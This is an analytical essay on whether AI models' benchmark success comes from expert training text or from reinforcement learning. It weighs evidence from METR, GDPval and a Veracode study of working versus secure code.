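The success of released models on tests doesn't show that expert text made them competent. Their developers also filtered the web text, paid experts for demonstrations and judgements, and used reinforcement learning. Many of the models could run programs or search the web during the tests. Even comparing two versions of a model can't isolate one of these causes if the developer changed several at once.

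Comparing fields partly solves this problem. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where software can check the results, as with proofs and programs. If reinforcement learning explains most of the models' success, they should be strongest there. The evidence roughly fits this prediction, since models match skilled people on METR's coding tasks but not on most freelance projects.

However, these fields differ in other ways. Programmers leave nearly complete records of their work in text, and a vast amount of code is public. A freelance project may require a model to watch a video or inspect a three-dimensional design. Learning from better records could therefore produce the same pattern without reinforcement learning. Researchers can also detect progress more easily in fields where answers are easy to score.

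Some results don't fit the prediction. Models have improved very quickly on GDPval, which covers law, nursing and other work that software can't easily check. METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score. Reinforcement learning may still be the cause, because developers can use experts' marking schemes in place of automatic checks, or skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. So strength in a field without automatic checks can't be credited to copying experts.

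A comparison within programming avoids some of these difficulties. Working code and secure code come from the same programmers and websites, but the usual tests only check whether a program works. Veracode found that models had improved at writing working code but were not writing more secure code. This suggests that checks mattered more than the supply of text, and that errors from training text can persist where nothing penalises them. The evidence is indirect, because secure code may be harder to learn, and Veracode did not know what each developer had rewarded in training.
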